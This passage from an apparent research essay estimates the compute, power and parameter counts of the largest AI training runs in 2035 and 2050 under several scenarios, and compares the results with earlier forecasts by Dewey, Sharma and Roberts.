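| 30 gigawatts | 2.6×10³⁰ | 7×10³¹ | 1.7×10³² |
| 200 gigawatts | 1.7×10³¹ | 4.5×10³² | 1.1×10³³ |
| 2,000 gigawatts | 1.7×10³² | 4.5×10³³ | 1.1×10³⁴ |

The largest run has about 4,400 times the compute of the smallest. For dense models, that means about 66 times as many parameters, 10 quadrillion compared with 150 trillion.

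A private company with chips near the limit could do as much computing as a planetary commitment whose chips had stopped improving. As long as chips keep improving, a project with less power can therefore catch up by waiting. A company that never used more than 30 gigawatts would match the 2035 national run after another six to eight years of progress. To match the 2035 planetary run, it would need chips twice as efficient as the near-limit chips.

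Power won't stay fixed until 2050. Fan and colleagues' projections for that year imply that the world's data centres will together draw an average of 205 to 570 gigawatts. A 30-gigawatt run would use 5–15% of that, which is plausible for a private developer, but a 2,000-gigawatt run would need several times the total.

Six of the nine runs in the table are larger than 10³² FLOP, and four of those are more than four times that size. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the delay limit is 10³² FLOP, so most of these figures are better read as computing shared among many models, experiments and users.

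*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) provides a partial check. Its five scenarios put the total computing power of the world's relevant chips at 10²³ to 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2035 and 10²³ to 3×10²⁷ FLOP/s in 2050. Only the planetary case is comparable, because only it would use most of the world's chips for one purpose. It needs 4×10²⁵ useful FLOP/s in 2035, more than even the highest scenario, so a planetary commitment by then would be extraordinarily fast. In 2050 it needs 2×10²⁵ to 1.3×10²⁷ useful FLOP/s, which is within the scenarios' range.

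The lowest scenario already looks too low. If sales grow as expected, the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will have a combined peak speed of about 10²³ FLOP/s at 8 bits. The lowest scenario would then mean almost no growth for the next nine years.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table shows how far apart the highest and lowest results are when only one assumption is changed at a time. The effect on dense parameters is the square root of the effect on compute.

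| Assumption | Range | Effect on compute | Effect on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for the run | 30 to 2,000 gigawatts | 67-fold | 8-fold |
| Chip efficiency in 2050 | 10¹³ to 6.6×10¹⁴ FLOP per joule | 66-fold | 8-fold |
| Chip efficiency in 2035 | 8×10¹² to 4×10¹³ FLOP per joule | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Run length | 2 to 9 months | 4.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Age of the chips | All new, or bought over 7 to 10 years | 2- to 3-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
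| Utilisation | 30% to 40% | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Sparsity | 1 to 30 | None | 9-fold (total parameters) |

Power matters most in 2035 because chips can improve only a limited amount in nine years. By 2050 the uncertainty about chips is as large as the uncertainty about power. Sparsity matters slightly more than either for the total number of parameters.

The power figure also depends on a judgement about how much of the available power goes into one run. A private industry with several hundred gigawatts might put 30 into one run or only 5, depending on how many companies share the chips and how many customers they serve. Epoch AI's old guess of 26% of world compute is 3 to 13 times the 2–8% that one run probably uses now. This difference is larger than that from any other assumption about 2035 except the choice of future.

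Several smaller changes together can reverse the order of neighbouring futures. Suppose chip efficiency improves by only 26% a year, the government buys its chips evenly over seven years, and the run lasts 60 days. The national run would then perform 4.6×10³⁰ FLOP, slightly less than the private run in the first table. Under the same assumptions, the planetary run would still be well ahead of that private run.

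Sharma reports a wider uncertainty, of 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude either way, but it applies to the number of human brains a given energy supply could match, not to the size of a training run.

### How earlier scenarios have held up

Other authors have tried to put numbers on very large training runs. Dewey, in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), expected projects costing $1 billion to $100 billion to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP within 20 to 50 years. Sharma projects three sizes for 2035: 10³¹·⁴, 10³²·¹ and 10³⁵·⁵ FLOP. With the chips and run length assumed above for 2035, those runs would need very different amounts of power:

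| Scenario | Training compute (FLOP) | Power for 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey, low | 10²⁸ | 0.06 gigawatts | A small part of one large AI site |
| Sharma, "Current" | 2.5×10³¹ | 140 gigawatts | Close to the national run |
| Sharma, "Better" | 1.2×10³² | 700 gigawatts | A fifth of the world's electricity |
| Dewey, high | 10³⁴ | 58,000 gigawatts | Three times the world's energy use |
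| Sharma, "Optimistic" | 3×10³⁵ | 1.7 million gigawatts | Nearly 90 times the world's energy use |

Sharma's results depend almost entirely on the growth rate. All three futures start from 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The first grows 3.51-fold a year, a rate fitted to twelve well-known models since 2012. The second grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate from a 2022 study, and the third grows tenfold. After nine years, tenfold growth gives a result about 12,000 times larger than 3.51-fold growth does.

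Sharma chose the tenfold rate, which is not based on past data, to test what projects such as Stargate and Terafab might make possible. Sharma calls the result a stress test because it would require chips near or beyond Landauer's limit, even if training used 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as in 2026.

The first scenario is more realistic, but it is unclear which future it belongs to, because Sharma pairs it with 10¹³ FLOP per joule in one part of the paper and 10¹⁴ in another. A 100-day run would need 280 gigawatts at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, more than the national effort, and 28 gigawatts at 10¹⁴, slightly less than the private run. The starting point is also a little out of date, since Grok 4 had already used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

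Dewey multiplied a budget by the amount of computing a dollar buys. The results span a factor of a million. Budgets account for a factor of 100, and the price of computing accounts for the remaining 10,000, because Dewey expected a dollar to buy between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ FLOP, up from about 10¹⁷ in 2020.

Prices have moved quickly towards the lower figure. At 10¹² useful FLOP per joule, a gigawatt of power supports 3×10²⁸ FLOP a year. If that costs $8.5 billion, a dollar buys nearly 4×10¹⁸ FLOP, close to 40 times as much as in 2020. Shorter number formats account for part of that gain.

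The upper figure is doubtful, because electricity would cost too much even if chips were free. Ho and colleagues point out that a limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computing a fixed budget can buy, unless power gets cheaper. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a near-limit chip could perform about 3×10²² FLOP per dollar of electricity. Dewey's figure of 10²³ FLOP per dollar would therefore need much cheaper electricity, or chips with almost none of today's losses. Even at near-limit efficiency, a run of 10³⁴ FLOP would draw about 1,750 gigawatts for 100 days, so it belongs in the planetary future rather than in a $100 billion project.

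Dewey wanted to find out whether future runs could produce models that match human abilities. Dewey calculated from estimates of the brain's computing speed that 2 trillion to 20 quadrillion parameters should be enough for any task a person can do in a second. All three dense models in the 2035 illustration fall within that range. The estimate assumes no major improvement in algorithms for decades, an assumption that has already proved too cautious. It also predates the Chinchilla rule, as Dewey acknowledged in 2022, so its model sizes are less reliable than its compute figures.

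Private budgets have changed the most since these estimates. The largest training runs of 2020 cost a few million dollars, and Dewey thought costs might rise gradually to $1 billion, roughly what the Large Hadron Collider costs to run each year. The $100 billion end of the range was for a national project like Manhattan or Apollo, which Dewey estimated at $60 billion and $140 billion a year when scaled to the 2020 economy. Companies now seem likely to spend more than $1 billion on a single run by 2027 and to pass 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 or 2028, more than a decade earlier than Dewey's estimate of 20 to 50 years.

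In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the venture-capital firm Sequoia, the physicist Roberts counted how many more times the cost of a training cluster could rise tenfold from about $100 million. Companies could afford two or three more tenfold increases, the United States could probably spend $100 billion to $1 trillion at most, and five increases would use up the resources of the whole world. Gravity sets a much more distant limit, since about 10³⁷ servers in one place would collapse into a black hole.

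Counting only dollars understates how far compute can grow. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after about nine years, which adds an extra step every decade. Even counted in dollars, though, private investment has grown quickly. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to cost more than $100 billion when finished, which would already take companies to the end of their three steps.

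Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That money pays for research and serving customers as well as training, so it isn't the cost of a single run. The cluster for the private run in 2035 would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion, about as much as Roberts thought the whole United States could spend.
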